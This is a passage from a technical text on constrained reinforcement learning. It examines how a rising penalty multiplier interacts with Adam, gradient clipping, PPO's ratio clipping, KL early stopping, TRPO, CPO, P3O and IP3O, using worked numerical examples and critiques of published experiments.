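u(n) = [β₁ⁿ + k(1 − β₁ⁿ)] / √[β₂ⁿ + k²(1 − β₂ⁿ)]

Before the change, u is 1. For the usual decay rates, the formula gives these values:

| Steps after the change | Gradient ten times larger | Gradient ten times smaller |
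|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| 17 | 5.2 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.16 |
| 3,000 | 1.03 | 0.41 |

After a tenfold jump in the gradient, updates peak at 5.2 times their normal size on the 17th step, when m has nearly reached its new level but v is still far below its own. After a tenfold drop, updates shrink to about a tenth of their normal size, and 1,000 steps later they are still near a sixth. The effect of the drop lasts longer because the old large squared gradients in v decay by only 0.1 percent per step. In total, the jump moves the parameter as far as about 1,100 extra normal updates would, and the drop reduces its movement by the equivalent of about 3,400.

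The peak is higher than Kingma and Ba's analysis suggests. They give an upper bound of (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate, which is 3.2 times for these decay rates. They associate this bound with a gradient that was zero at every step but the current one. A lasting jump can exceed it because the running average m keeps growing for several steps. Late in training, the correct ceiling is about 7.3 times the learning rate, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

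In safe reinforcement learning, a sudden rise in λ can therefore make the policy take unusually long steps even with Adam. Dividing the gradient by 1 + λ reduces this effect, a purpose it doesn't serve when λ is fixed. If λ jumps from 1 to 9 in the two-parameter example, the second parameter's gradient goes from −0.8 to −7.2 without the division, and its updates peak at 5.0 times normal. With the division, the gradient goes from −0.4 to −0.72, and the updates peak at 1.7 times normal.

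A gradual change has the same effect, but milder. If the gradient doubled every 500 steps, updates would be about 1.9 times their normal size while the growth lasted.

### Resetting Adam's clock

Ellis and colleagues propose Adam-Rel as a remedy for such jumps. It keeps both running averages but resets the step count t to zero whenever the objective changes, which in PPO happens with every new batch of data. The reset brings back Adam's bias corrections from the start of training, which multiply the update by √(1 − β₂ⁿ)/(1 − β₁ⁿ) on the nth step of the batch. After a tenfold jump, the first update is 0.57 times the learning rate instead of 1.8 times, and the 17th is 0.81 times instead of 5.2 times.

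Adam-Rel applies the same correction whether or not the gradient has jumped. With a steady gradient, its first update is 0.32 times the learning rate and its twelfth is 0.15 times. Over a batch of 16 steps, a common number for PPO, the average is 0.18 times. An update after a jump can therefore still be up to 5.2 times as large as the one Adam-Rel would otherwise take at that point. Raising the learning rate to make up for the smaller updates makes the updates after a jump large again. Ellis and colleagues did use a higher rate with Adam-Rel for PPO on Atari video games, 0.002 compared with 0.00025 for Adam.

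Adam-Rel nevertheless did well in experiments. On ten Atari games, DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, reached 65.7 percent of human performance with Adam-Rel and 28.8 percent with Adam. Erasing the running averages as well as the step count gave 23.5 percent, so keeping the averages was important. On a different set of 12 games, Adam-Rel had a higher average than Adam over the middle half of the scores but a lower median. With PPO, Adam-Rel beat Adam on 33 of 55 games, and its 75th-percentile score was 338 percent of human performance, compared with 220 percent for Adam.

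Protection from large jumps probably explains little of this. When Ellis and colleagues trained PPO on Craftax-Classic, the gradient norm rose by only 29 percent after a new batch with Adam and by 45 percent with Adam-Rel. They suggest that when jumps are small, Adam-Rel helps mainly by shortening the steps within each batch, which acts like a declining learning rate. Their tasks had no cost signal and no λ, so whether Adam-Rel helps when a multiplier jumps is an open question.

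Another option is to use the same value for β₁ and β₂. Then m and v are weighted averages with identical weights, and since the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, no update late in training is longer than the learning rate allows. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) explains the benefit of equal decay rates similarly. It shows that, under certain conditions, the gradients of a PPO robot policy grow as the policy becomes less random, and growing gradients make Adam's updates too long. In Ellis and colleagues' PPO experiments, however, equal decay rates were no better than the usual ones.

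### Clipping the gradient's length

Many programs limit the length of the gradient vector before passing it to Adam. If the length G exceeds a limit c, they multiply the vector by c/G. This gradient-norm clipping is separate from PPO's clipping of probability ratios. A common value of c for PPO is 0.5, though NVIDIA uses 1.0 in a current configuration for training a robot to move at a set velocity.

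With plain gradient ascent, the limit c on gradient length keeps every step no longer than αc, however large λ gets. With Adam, the limit reduces the jumps in gradient length when λ changes. For example, if a change in λ multiplies a gradient of length 0.4 by ten and the limit is 0.5, the length that reaches Adam rises by only 25 percent, from 0.4 to 0.5. If every gradient is well over the limit, Adam receives vectors of constant length, and a change in λ changes only their direction.

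Clipping keeps each gradient's direction but can change the direction of their average, which can alter the trade-off between reward and cost. Suppose unsafe events are rare, and nine out of ten small batches contain none. Their gradient is the reward gradient, (1, 0). The tenth has a cost gradient of (6, 8), so the average cost gradient is (0.6, 0.8), as in the running example. At λ = 1 the tenth batch's weighted gradient is (−5, −8), and the average over all ten is (0.4, −0.8), which lowers cost. With a limit of 1, clipping shortens the tenth gradient from 9.4 to 1, and the average becomes (0.85, −0.08), which raises cost. Increasing λ doesn't help, because the tenth gradient is already at the limit. The example is extreme, and larger batches would spread the unsafe events more evenly, but if λ climbs without affecting cost, a designer has reason to check how often the program clips.

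### What the penalty can crowd out

PPO usually trains a critic for reward alongside the policy, and in safe reinforcement learning it also trains one for cost. FSRL multiplies the critics' loss by 0.25 and adds it to the policy's loss. If the user limits the gradient's length, the limit applies to the policy and the critics together. AgileRL's manual page *LLM Proximal Policy Optimization (LLM PPO)* lists this kind of joint clipping as an option for language model training.

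When the policy's and critics' gradients are clipped under a joint limit, a longer policy gradient makes clipping shrink the critics' gradient more. Suppose the critics' gradient has length 1, the limit is also 1, and the policy's gradient is the one in the running example, without division by 1 + λ. At λ = 1 the joint length is 1.34, so clipping reduces the critics' gradient to 0.75. At λ = 9 the joint length is 8.5, and the critics' gradient falls to 0.12. With plain gradient ascent, the critics would learn at less than a sixth of their speed at λ = 1 for as long as λ stayed at 9. Adam cancels a constant reduction, but slowly. If λ jumped from 1 to 9, the critics' updates would still be a quarter of their normal size after 1,000 steps. The critics would learn most slowly just after the penalty changed and the policy began to behave differently, when accurate predictions matter most.

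Dividing the policy's loss by 1 + λ largely prevents this. The critics' gradient then falls by one sixth, from 0.91 to 0.76. FSRL divides only the policy's loss, as this purpose requires.

Adam doesn't preserve the balance between signals that share parameters. It computes one divisor per parameter from the sum of all the gradients, so the largest signal largely determines how much the others are scaled. If the policy and the critic share layers, and a heavier penalty makes the policy's gradient ten times as long, the critic's contribution to each update of those layers falls to about a tenth of its previous size and stays there even after λ stops changing. The entropy bonus always shares the policy's parameters. If the policy gradient isn't scaled down to offset a large λ, the bonus keeps its weight relative to reward but contributes much less to each step, and the policy may stop exploring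 sooner.

Limiting the gradient's total length doesn't restore the balance, as an experiment on forecasting models illustrates. In *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026) trained a network with plain gradient steps on three kinds of data whose scales gave their gradients relative weights of 1, 10 and 100. The network learned the largest-scale data 50 times faster than the smallest. Shrinking the gradient to the length it had in a balanced run left the disparity in place, because all three contributions shrank by the same factor.

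### A learning rate that depends on λ

A different approach is to leave the gradient alone and lower the learning rate as λ rises. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive such a rule from the smoothness of the objective. A function is smooth with constant L if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The larger L is, the sooner a gradient becomes outdated and the shorter a safe step must be. If the reward has constant L_R and the cost L_C, the Lagrangian has at most

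L(λ) = L_R + λL_C

Chen and colleagues then bound how far the policy remains, after one gradient step, from the best value of the Lagrangian at the current λ. They obtain two bounds. The part of the first that depends on the learning rate α is proportional to L(λ)α² − α, which is smallest at

α = 1 / (2L(λ))

The second bound contains 1 + L(λ)²α² − μα, where μ measures how strongly the objective curves towards its optimum. It is smallest at

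α = μ / (2L(λ)²)

If L_R and L_C are both 1, raising λ from 1 to 5 raises L(λ) from 2 to 6. The first rule then cuts the learning rate to a third of its previous value, and the second cuts it to a ninth. Both rules minimise a worst-case bound, which may be far above the actual error. The derivation assumes the objective is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single optimum. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is generally false in reinforcement learning but suggest it may hold near a local optimum.

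To motivate the rule, they trained PPO-Lagrangian with λ fixed at 1 or 5 and a learning rate of 0.0006 or 0.0003, five runs each. The task was CarRun, in which a simulated car has to make progress without leaving its lane or breaking a speed limit. The higher rate did better at λ = 1, where the lower one left the policy over the cost limit of 10, but the lower rate did better at λ = 5. They tested only two rates, so the best rate at either λ could be one they didn't try.

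Since L_R, L_C and μ are expensive to estimate, the practical version replaces them with constants that the user sets. The first rule becomes

α = H₁ / (λ + H₂)

with H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 3. This gives 0.00033 at λ = 0, 0.00025 at λ = 1 and 0.000125 at λ = 5, so it halves the rate between 1 and 5, as the fixed-λ test suggested. The second rule uses 0.015/(λ + 6)², which goes from 0.00042 at λ = 0 to 0.00012 at λ = 5.

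### How well the rule works

Chen and colleagues compared the two rules with four constant learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.001, on four tasks. In two tasks, a ball or a car had to run, as in CarRun. In the other two, it earned reward for moving in a circle that extended beyond the permitted area. The adaptive rates beat every constant rate in both circle tasks and roughly matched the best constant rate in both running tasks. The lowest constant rate was the worst in all four. Chen and colleagues found similar results with a second algorithm, DDPG-Lagrangian, for which they chose different values of H₁ and H₂.

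A single pair of constants worked on all four tasks, and that is a real convenience, because no constant rate was best everywhere. A second experiment tested how much the choice of constants matters. On CarRun, they multiplied the constant rate of 0.00025 and the numerators of both rules by eight factors between 0.2 and 4, with five runs per setting:

| Learning rate | Average return | Average cost (limit 10) | Settings over the limit | Best return within the limit |
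|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 514 | 9.0 | 3 of 8 | 536 |
| H₁/(λ + H₂) | 529 | 11.0 | 4 of 8 | 538 |
| Inverse square | 531 | 9.9 | 3 of 8 | 542 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that both rules outperform a constant rate over a wide range. The adaptive rates produced about 3 percent more return on average, but only about 1 percent more when the lowest setting is excluded. In that setting, the constant rate was 0.00005 and the policy learned slowly. The adaptive rates were no better at keeping to the limit, and the first rule exceeded it on average. The highest constant rate produced the lowest cost in the experiment, 1.3, with a return of 530.

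Many of these differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. The first rule's best result within the limit has a cost of 9.98 with a standard deviation of 6, so some of its five runs must have exceeded 10. Changing H₂ by 10 or 20 percent in either direction put each rule over the limit in one case out of four. CarRun is also an easy task. According to FSRL's documentation, most algorithms solve it in about two minutes.

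### Theory and code describe different updates

The theorem covers plain gradient steps on the undivided Lagrangian, J_R − λ(J_C − d), but the experiments used Adam on a loss divided by 1 + λ. Chen and colleagues include the factor 1/(1 + λ) in their training loss, and they report running FSRL with its default settings apart from the learning rates. FSRL applies this division by default, and the code for its PPO-Lagrangian agent creates a single Adam optimiser for the policy and the critics.

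Dividing the objective by 1 + λ also divides its smoothness constant:

L(λ) / (1 + λ) = (L_R + λL_C) / (1 + λ)

This is a weighted average of L_R and L_C, so it stays bounded as λ grows, and it doesn't change at all if the two constants are equal. However much less smooth the cost is than the reward, the average would rise by at most two thirds between λ = 1 and λ = 5, so the first rule would lower the learning rate by at most 40 percent, from 0.0006 to 0.00036. The average could also fall. In the theory, H₂ stands for L_R/L_C, so a value of 3 means that the reward is less smooth than the cost. The divided objective then becomes smoother as λ rises, and the same theorem would give a learning rate 50 percent higher at λ = 5 than at λ = 1.

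Adam weakens the link further. Multiplying an objective by a constant scales its gradient and curvature by the same factor but leaves Adam's steps unchanged. The growth in L(λ) that comes only from adding a larger multiple of the cost is therefore no reason to lower the learning rate, with or without the division.

### Why a lower rate might still help

Yet the better of the two learning rates fell as λ rose. The experiments don't isolate the cause, so the explanations below are inferences.

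Raising the penalty weight may change the shape of the objective as well as its scale. A speed limit is a sharp boundary, and near it a small change in the policy can have a large effect on cost. At λ = 5 that cost has more weight in the objective. Close to the best policy, the reward and cost gradients nearly cancel, which leaves a small gradient in a region of high curvature, where a step of fixed length can overshoot. Grieco and colleagues make a similar argument about policies that become less random. Adam compensates for the growing gradients, but the curvature grows faster, so they propose lowering the learning rate with the square of the policy's standard deviation even when using Adam.

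Noise is another possible explanation. If unsafe events are rare, a heavier penalty makes Adam's steps more random, and a lower learning rate would average the noise over more data.

The explanation may also lie in FSRL itself. Its PPO-Lagrangian clips the probability ratio in the reward term but not in the cost term, so at λ = 5 five sixths of the weight is on the unclipped term. A lower learning rate could be compensating for the missing clipping. FSRL also uses one Adam optimiser for all the networks, so halving the learning rate halves it for the critics too. The cost critic matters more at λ = 5 and may learn better with smaller steps.

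Gradient-norm clipping could have contributed if it was active. The agent's code sets no limit by default, but FSRL's *Get Started* describes training scripts that can load separate default settings for each task. Chance could also explain the result, since each setting had five runs on one task.

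## How clipping and trust regions limit a weighted update

PPO's clipping is meant to keep each update close to the policy that collected the data, but it is a fairly weak safeguard against a large λ. The size of the weighted advantage affects how far an action's probability moves in a single gradient step, and clipping responds only after the probability has moved.

### What the clip tests

Whether PPO clips a recorded action depends on its probability ratio ρ and on the sign of its advantage A. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, work through the cases. The table gives the derivative of the action's objective with respect to ρ, which is the strength of the push on its probability:

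| Probability ratio | A positive | A negative |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − ε | A | 0 |
| Inside the range | A | A |
| Above 1 + ε | 0 | A |

The size of the advantage A affects the derivatives but not the conditions for clipping. If every advantage in a batch grows tenfold, clipping still removes the gradient at the same ratios, and the remaining gradients are ten times as large.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the recorded action both earns reward and avoids cost (A_R = 1, A_C = −1), so its combined advantage is 1 + λ. The action's probability is a logistic function of a single parameter, and training takes plain gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.5. At λ = 0, one step raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.56. The ratio of new to old probability is then 1.12, inside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. At λ = 9, one step raises the probability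 to 0.92, the ratio is 1.85, and the KL divergence is about 80 times as large as at λ = 0. Clipping removes the action's gradient from the next step on, but by then the policy is far outside the range. Dividing the combined advantage by 1 + λ would have prevented this, because the advantage would have been 1 at both values of λ.

Clipping stops an action from pushing the policy further but doesn't pull the policy back. Colletti and Holzinger prove that the gradient of the clipped objective is identical to that of a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each action. The coefficient is zero for an unclipped action. For a clipped action, it is just large enough to cancel the advantage, whatever the advantage's size, so there is no pull in the opposite direction. The action's probability ratio returns to the clipping range only if the gradients of other actions move it there.

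### When clipping is inactive

At the start of each batch the new policy equals the old one, so every ratio is 1 and every action is inside the clipping range. Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at this point. A program that takes only one gradient step per batch therefore never clips, so clipping does not reduce λ's effect on the length of that step.

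Clipping can also have little effect when an update consists of several small steps. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO, a relative of PPO for language models that compares several answers to the same prompt. It shows that with fresh data and a learning rate much smaller than the clipping range, clipping changes the policy's average movement only by an amount of the order of the learning rate squared. GRPO standardises its advantages, so the learning rate alone is a fair measure of its step size. With a raw weighted advantage, the learning rate times the advantage has to be small. Raising the penalty weight λ can therefore activate clipping even if the learning rate stays the same.

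Researchers dispute how much clipping matters in practice. Without it, PPO did worse than a random policy in Schulman and colleagues' test, mostly because of one task. But Colletti and Holzinger cite later work by Engstrom and colleagues, who attribute most of PPO's gain over TRPO to details of the code. They also cite Ilyas and colleagues, who find that such details do more than clipping to keep the new policy near the old one. If these findings are right, a designer shouldn't rely on clipping alone to limit how far a growing λ moves the policy.

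### Stopping early on KL divergence

Many programs also end the update early once the KL divergence from the old policy is too large. OmniSafe measures the divergence over the whole batch after each full pass through the data. FSRL stops when its estimate for a pass exceeds 1.5 times the target, or 0.03 by default. Its estimate is cruder, an average of differences in log-probability. FSRL records these differences just before each gradient step, so the estimate lags behind the policy.

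Unlike clipping, early stopping allows fewer steps when the steps are longer. Suppose each pass moves the policy the same distance in the same direction, and the first produces a KL divergence of 0.0005. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so it is 0.018 after six passes and 0.0245 after seven, when a program with a limit of 0.02 stops. If a heavier penalty makes the steps three times as long, the program stops after three passes, at 0.04. If the steps are ten times as long, it stops after one pass, at 0.05. The program can't run less than one pass, and neither library undoes the pass that exceeded the limit.

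Stopping early also shortens the critics' training, because both libraries update the critics in the same loop as the policy. In the example, a tenfold increase in step length reduces the critics' training from seven passes per batch to one. The critics would then learn least from each batch when the penalty is heavy, which is when the policy depends most on accurate cost estimates.

### Three ways to clip two signals

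With a reward and a cost, a programmer has to decide what to clip, and common implementations of PPO-Lagrangian differ.

OmniSafe combines the advantages into (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ) and passes the result to its ordinary PPO function, which clips once. That function then adds any entropy bonus without dividing it by 1 + λ.

Stooke and colleagues clip the reward and cost signals separately, using "an analogous clipped surrogate objective for the cost as for the reward", but they don't give the formula in the main text. Since the policy should lower cost, the natural counterpart of PPO's minimum is a maximum, max(ρA_C, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A_C), which the program multiplies by λ and subtracts.

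FSRL clips only the reward term. It multiplies the unclipped cost term, ρA_C, by λ, then multiplies the sum of the two terms by 1/(1 + λ).

These choices can produce opposite updates from the same data. Take an action with A_R = 1 and A_C = 0.5, so that it earns reward but is also more dangerous than average. At λ = 3 its combined advantage, after division by 4, is (1 − 1.5)/4 = −0.125. The derivative of the objective with respect to the ratio is then:

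| Probability ratio | One clip on the sum | Separate clips | Clip on reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.125 |
| 1.0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 1.3 | −0.125 | −0.375 | −0.375 |

Inside the clipping range, all three methods make the action less likely. They differ at a ratio of 0.7, where the action's probability has already fallen by 30 percent. With one clip on the sum, the gradient is zero because the combined advantage is negative and the ratio is below 0.8. With separate clips, the cost term's gradient is zero, but the reward term stays active because PPO does not clip it when an action with a positive advantage has become less likely. Only the reward's derivative of 1, divided by 4, remains, so the update makes the action more likely again. With a clip on the reward only, both terms stay active and the update keeps lowering the action's probability.

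Separate clips have this restoring effect whenever A_R and A_C have the same sign, because reward and cost then push the action's probability in opposite directions. Once the ratio leaves the clipping range, the term that would push it further out is removed and the term that pushes it back remains. This holds the policy closer to the old one than a single clip does, but the update for that action no longer weighs reward against cost. At a ratio of 0.7, for example, the push on the dangerous action depends only on its reward, and λ affects it only through the division. When A_R and A_C have opposite signs, both terms push in the same direction, and separate clips give the same result as a single clip.

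The penalty weight also determines whether a single clip limits increases or decreases in an action's probability ratio. In the example, the combined advantage is proportional to 1 − 0.5λ, so it changes sign at λ = 2. At λ = 1.9 it is +0.017, and the clip removes the action's gradient once the ratio exceeds 1.2. At λ = 2.1 it is −0.016, and the clip removes the gradient once the ratio falls below 0.8. The switch causes no sudden jump because the gradient is tiny on both sides of it and λ normally changes only between batches. Each action with conflicting signals has its own switching point, at λ = A_R/A_C. Separate clips never switch sides as λ changes, because their sides depend only on the signs of A_R and A_C.

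When only the reward term is clipped, clipping covers a smaller share of the objective as λ grows. In the limit, only the unclipped cost term remains, and early stopping is the main remaining limit on the size of the update. Moving a value of λ from one of these libraries to another therefore keeps the nominal trade-off between reward and cost but may produce quite different updates.

### TRPO and a fixed KL distance

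TRPO, PPO's forerunner, takes the size of the advantages out of the step altogether. Its theory begins with a lower bound on how much a new policy improves on the old one. According to *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the improvement is at least the gain that the old policy's data predict, minus C times the largest KL divergence in any state, where

C = 4Mγ / (1 − γ)²

M is the largest absolute advantage, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward that comes one step later. Multiplying every advantage by ten multiplies both the predicted gain and the penalty coefficient C by ten, so the same policy maximises the bound. In practice this penalty is far too large. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times M, so the steps would be very small.

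A penalty with a user-chosen coefficient β does not have this invariance. Schulman and colleagues tested a version of PPO that maximises ρA − β·KL. Raising the advantages tenfold at a fixed β has the same effect as cutting β to a tenth, and for small changes it makes the best step ten times as long. They also tried an adaptive β, which doubles after any update whose KL divergence exceeds 1.5 times a target and halves when the divergence is well below the target. By the quadratic approximation, a tenfold jump in the advantages would produce successive updates with about 100, 25, 6 and 1.6 times the target divergence before β had doubled enough to correct for it. On their seven robot tasks, which had no cost signal, the adaptive version scored between 0.68 and 0.74, fixed coefficients between 0.62 and 0.72, and the best clipping range 0.82.

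TRPO replaces the penalty with a limit δ on the average KL divergence. To first order, the objective changes by gᵀΔθ, where g is the gradient of the weighted objective. With the quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, the problem for each update is:

maximise gᵀΔθ subject to ½ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ δ

The best step points along v = F⁻¹g, known as the natural gradient. To find its length, write the step as ηv and set the divergence equal to the limit, so that ½η²vᵀFv = δ. This gives the formula in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024):

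Δθ = √(2δ / vᵀFv) · v

Multiplying the objective by a positive constant c changes the gradient to cg and v to cv. This multiplies vᵀFv by c² and divides the square root by c, which cancels the factor of c in v and leaves Δθ unchanged.

The cancellation still holds in the rest of the algorithm. Because the formula relies on approximations, TRPO checks the proposed step on the recorded data and shortens it if necessary. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), TRPO accepts a step only if the predicted objective exceeds its old value and the measured KL divergence is within the limit. Multiplying the objective by c does not change the result of either test.

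Dividing by 1 + λ therefore has no effect in TRPO, where λ changes only the direction of the step. In the two-parameter example, suppose F is the identity matrix and δ is 0.02, so every step has length 0.2. The step is (0.09, −0.18) at λ = 1, (−0.10, −0.17) at λ = 9 and (−0.12, −0.16) at λ = 99. Over the same range of weights, the length of the undivided gradient grows from 0.89 to 98.4. This difference may partly explain why TRPO-Lagrangian did better than PPO-Lagrangian in Ray and colleagues' tests.

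TRPO's fixed step distance can amplify noise near the solution. When the reward and weighted cost gradients almost cancel, a plain gradient step becomes short, but TRPO scales whatever remains to the full distance. If the remainder is mostly sampling noise, the policy takes a full-length step in a mostly random direction. The check is poor at catching such steps because it uses the same noisy data. Lowering δ late in training can reduce the problem.

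TRPO also takes a lot of computation. It approximates v without forming F⁻¹, but the iterative method it uses needs repeated products with F, and the check adds further evaluations of the policy. Schulman and colleagues also point out that TRPO doesn't work with networks in which the policy and critic share parameters. With PPO, they tried to get similar stability from ordinary gradient steps, but lost the exact invariance to scale.

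### CPO: the limit as part of the update

Once a trust region fixes the distance, there is less need for a separate multiplier that adapts over many rounds. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, put the cost limit directly into the update. In the simplified form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, constrained policy optimization (CPO) solves this problem for every batch:

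maximise g_RᵀΔθ subject to J_C + g_CᵀΔθ ≤ d and ½ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ δ

The step should raise reward as much as possible, leave the predicted cost within the limit and stay inside the trust region. The solution still points along F⁻¹(g_R − λg_C) for some λ, but λ is now a by-product of the geometry and the current distance from the limit. The two-parameter example gives these steps, again with F as the identity matrix and δ = 0.02:

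| Current cost | Implied λ | Step | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 or more under the limit | 0 | (0.20, 0) | +0.20 |
| 0.05 under | 0.39 | (0.18, −0.08) | +0.18 |
| At the limit | 0.60 | (0.16, −0.12) | +0.16 |
| 0.10 over | 1.06 | (0.08, −0.18) | +0.08 |
| 0.20 over | unbounded | (−0.12, −0.16) | −0.12 |

Every step has length 0.2. The distance from the limit changes only the step's direction, and does so immediately, while an ordinary multiplier may need many rounds to rise or fall. If the policy is more than 0.2 over the limit, no step inside the trust region brings the predicted cost down to the limit. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a full step against the cost gradient.

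CPO's step also doesn't depend on the units of reward or cost, unlike division by 1 + λ. Multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change which step is best, and multiplying all costs and the limit by a constant doesn't change which steps are allowed.

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how unsafe one update can be. If CPO solved its problem exactly, with the true expected advantages, the new policy's discounted cost would be at most

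d + √(2δ) · γM_C / (1 − γ)²

where M_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The bound tightens as δ shrinks, but it is very loose at ordinary settings. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and M_C = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140. If the agent can incur at most one unit of cost per step, its discounted cost can never exceed 100, so in that case the bound rules out nothing.

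CPO also relies on an approximate prediction of cost. The prediction is linear, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, explains that even the quantity being linearised matches the true cost only to first order. Near a sharp hazard, a step of fixed length can leave the region where the prediction is accurate. Stooke and colleagues point out that simple Lagrangian methods did at least as well as CPO in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym tests, so limiting the step size evidently isn't enough if the step's effect on cost is poorly predicted.

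### P3O: a penalty that switches on at the limit

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep CPO's idea of a cost forecast but return to PPO's clipping and ordinary gradient steps. Their algorithm, P3O, minimises

−(clipped reward term) + κ · max(0, X)

where κ is a penalty factor and X is the forecast excess cost:

X = average of max(ρA_C, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A_C) + (1 − γ)(J_C − d)

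The average estimates how the update changes the cost, and the last term is the excess cost at the start of the batch. While X is negative, the penalty is zero, so P3O is the same as plain PPO. Once X is positive, the cost gradient has weight κ. P3O clips the reward and cost terms separately.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, before the approximations needed for sampling, P3O's objective has the same solutions as the constrained problem if κ is at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier at the optimum. So κ can be finite, and training doesn't have to find an exact value for it. But a very large κ is harmful because the worst-case approximation error grows in proportion to κ and to the square root of the KL divergence. They propose either raising κ during the update up to a maximum or standardising the advantages and using a fixed κ.

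P3O affects the step size like a multiplier that jumps between 0 and κ, and it does not divide the gradient to compensate. With κ = 9 and the gradients of the running example, the gradient's length jumps from 1 to 8.4 as the forecast crosses the limit. Adam responds to such jumps with temporarily longer steps. To contain them, P3O uses clipping and a rule that ends the update when the KL divergence leaves a set range.

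The clips also limit how much improvement the forecast can show. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, each action's contribution to the average can fall by at most 0.2 times its absolute cost advantage. If the absolute cost advantages average 0.2 and the signed ones average zero, the first part of X can't fall below −0.04. If γ is 0.99 and the policy starts 5 over its limit, the last term is 0.05. X then can't fall below 0.01, so the penalty stays on for the whole batch, however far the policy moves.

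Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS, a method that works out an ideal updated policy and then fits the network to it. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving in a wide circle but must stay in a narrower safe region. In PointGather, a simple robot collects apples and avoids bombs. These are averages over five runs:

| Method | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
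|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |
| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 | 34.5 | 3.14 | 0.51 |

P3O earned 34 percent more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on AntCircle and 31 percent more on PointGather. Zhang and colleagues give 24 and 23 percent, apparently because they divide by P3O's score. On AntCircle, PPO-Lagrangian used little more than half of its cost allowance, so its multiplier may have been too high for the limit, which could explain much of the gap. The PointGather result is stronger evidence for P3O because the two methods had almost equal costs, although P3O's average was slightly over the limit. Neither result isolates the effect of clipping, because P3O also sets the penalty weight by a different rule.

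### IP3O: a gradual penalty

P3O gives the policy no reason to keep away from the limit until its forecast crosses it. In 2025 Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a successor, IP3O, that starts earlier. It replaces max(0, X) with a smooth curve called CELU, which equals X above zero and α(exp(X/α) − 1) below. The weight on the cost gradient is the slope of this curve times a penalty factor, κ in P3O's notation:

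- κ when the forecast is over the limit
- κ·exp(X/α) when it is under the limit

The weight now rises continuously to κ, so crossing the limit no longer makes the gradient jump. The constant α determines how early the rise begins. At α = 0.5, the weight is 37 percent of κ when the forecast is 0.5 under the limit and 14 percent when it is 1 under. IP3O's formula measures X in units of total cost. If its code uses the same units, the penalty is almost zero until the policy is within about two units of a limit of 25.

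Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O, like P3O, preserves the solution of the constrained problem when the penalty factor is large enough. Their formula suggests that the policy instead settles slightly below the cost limit. If the right multiplier at the limit is 2 and κ is 10, the cost gradient there has five times the required weight, so the policy moves to lower costs until the weight has dropped to about 2. If the right multiplier changes little over that distance, the policy settles where exp(X/α) = 0.2, which is 0.8 below the limit when α = 0.5. A designer may want that margin, but it gives up some reward.

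Their printed clipping rule also differs from PPO's. It takes the minimum of the ratio and the clipped ratio before multiplying by the reward advantage, while PPO multiplies first. For a negative advantage, this would remove the gradient when a bad action has become too likely and keep it when the action has already become rare, which is the reverse of what PPO does. The formula is probably loose notation, since they say they use PPO's updates in practice, but a programmer who copied it would get a different algorithm.

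Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O on three groups of simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. On tasks with a speed limit, they report better returns than competing methods that stayed within the cost limit, including PPO-Lagrangian. On the Bullet Safety Gym tasks, which include CarRun and the circle tasks, IP3O kept to the cost limit best overall but gave up a little reward. On the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, with α set to 0.1, the policy earned much more reward in the goal tasks but often exceeded the cost limit. In a separate test on two running robots, α = 0.1 again produced more reward and frequent violations, while 0.5 kept costs within the limit and higher values brought little further improvement.

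Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with baselines adapted from OmniSafe, whose PPO-Lagrangian clips the weighted sum once and divides it by 1 + λ. IP3O clips reward and cost separately and doesn't divide by 1 + λ. The researchers also chose a different α for each group of tasks. IP3O's advantage could therefore come from the gradual penalty, the extra clip, larger policy updates or the choice of α.

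## Normalising rewards and costs before or after weighting them

Clipping acts on a signal that already includes the penalty weight λ. How strongly λ affects that signal depends on how the program normalises rewards and costs to a common scale. It can do this before or after applying λ, and the order affects both the trade-off between reward and cost and the step size.

### The units of reward and cost

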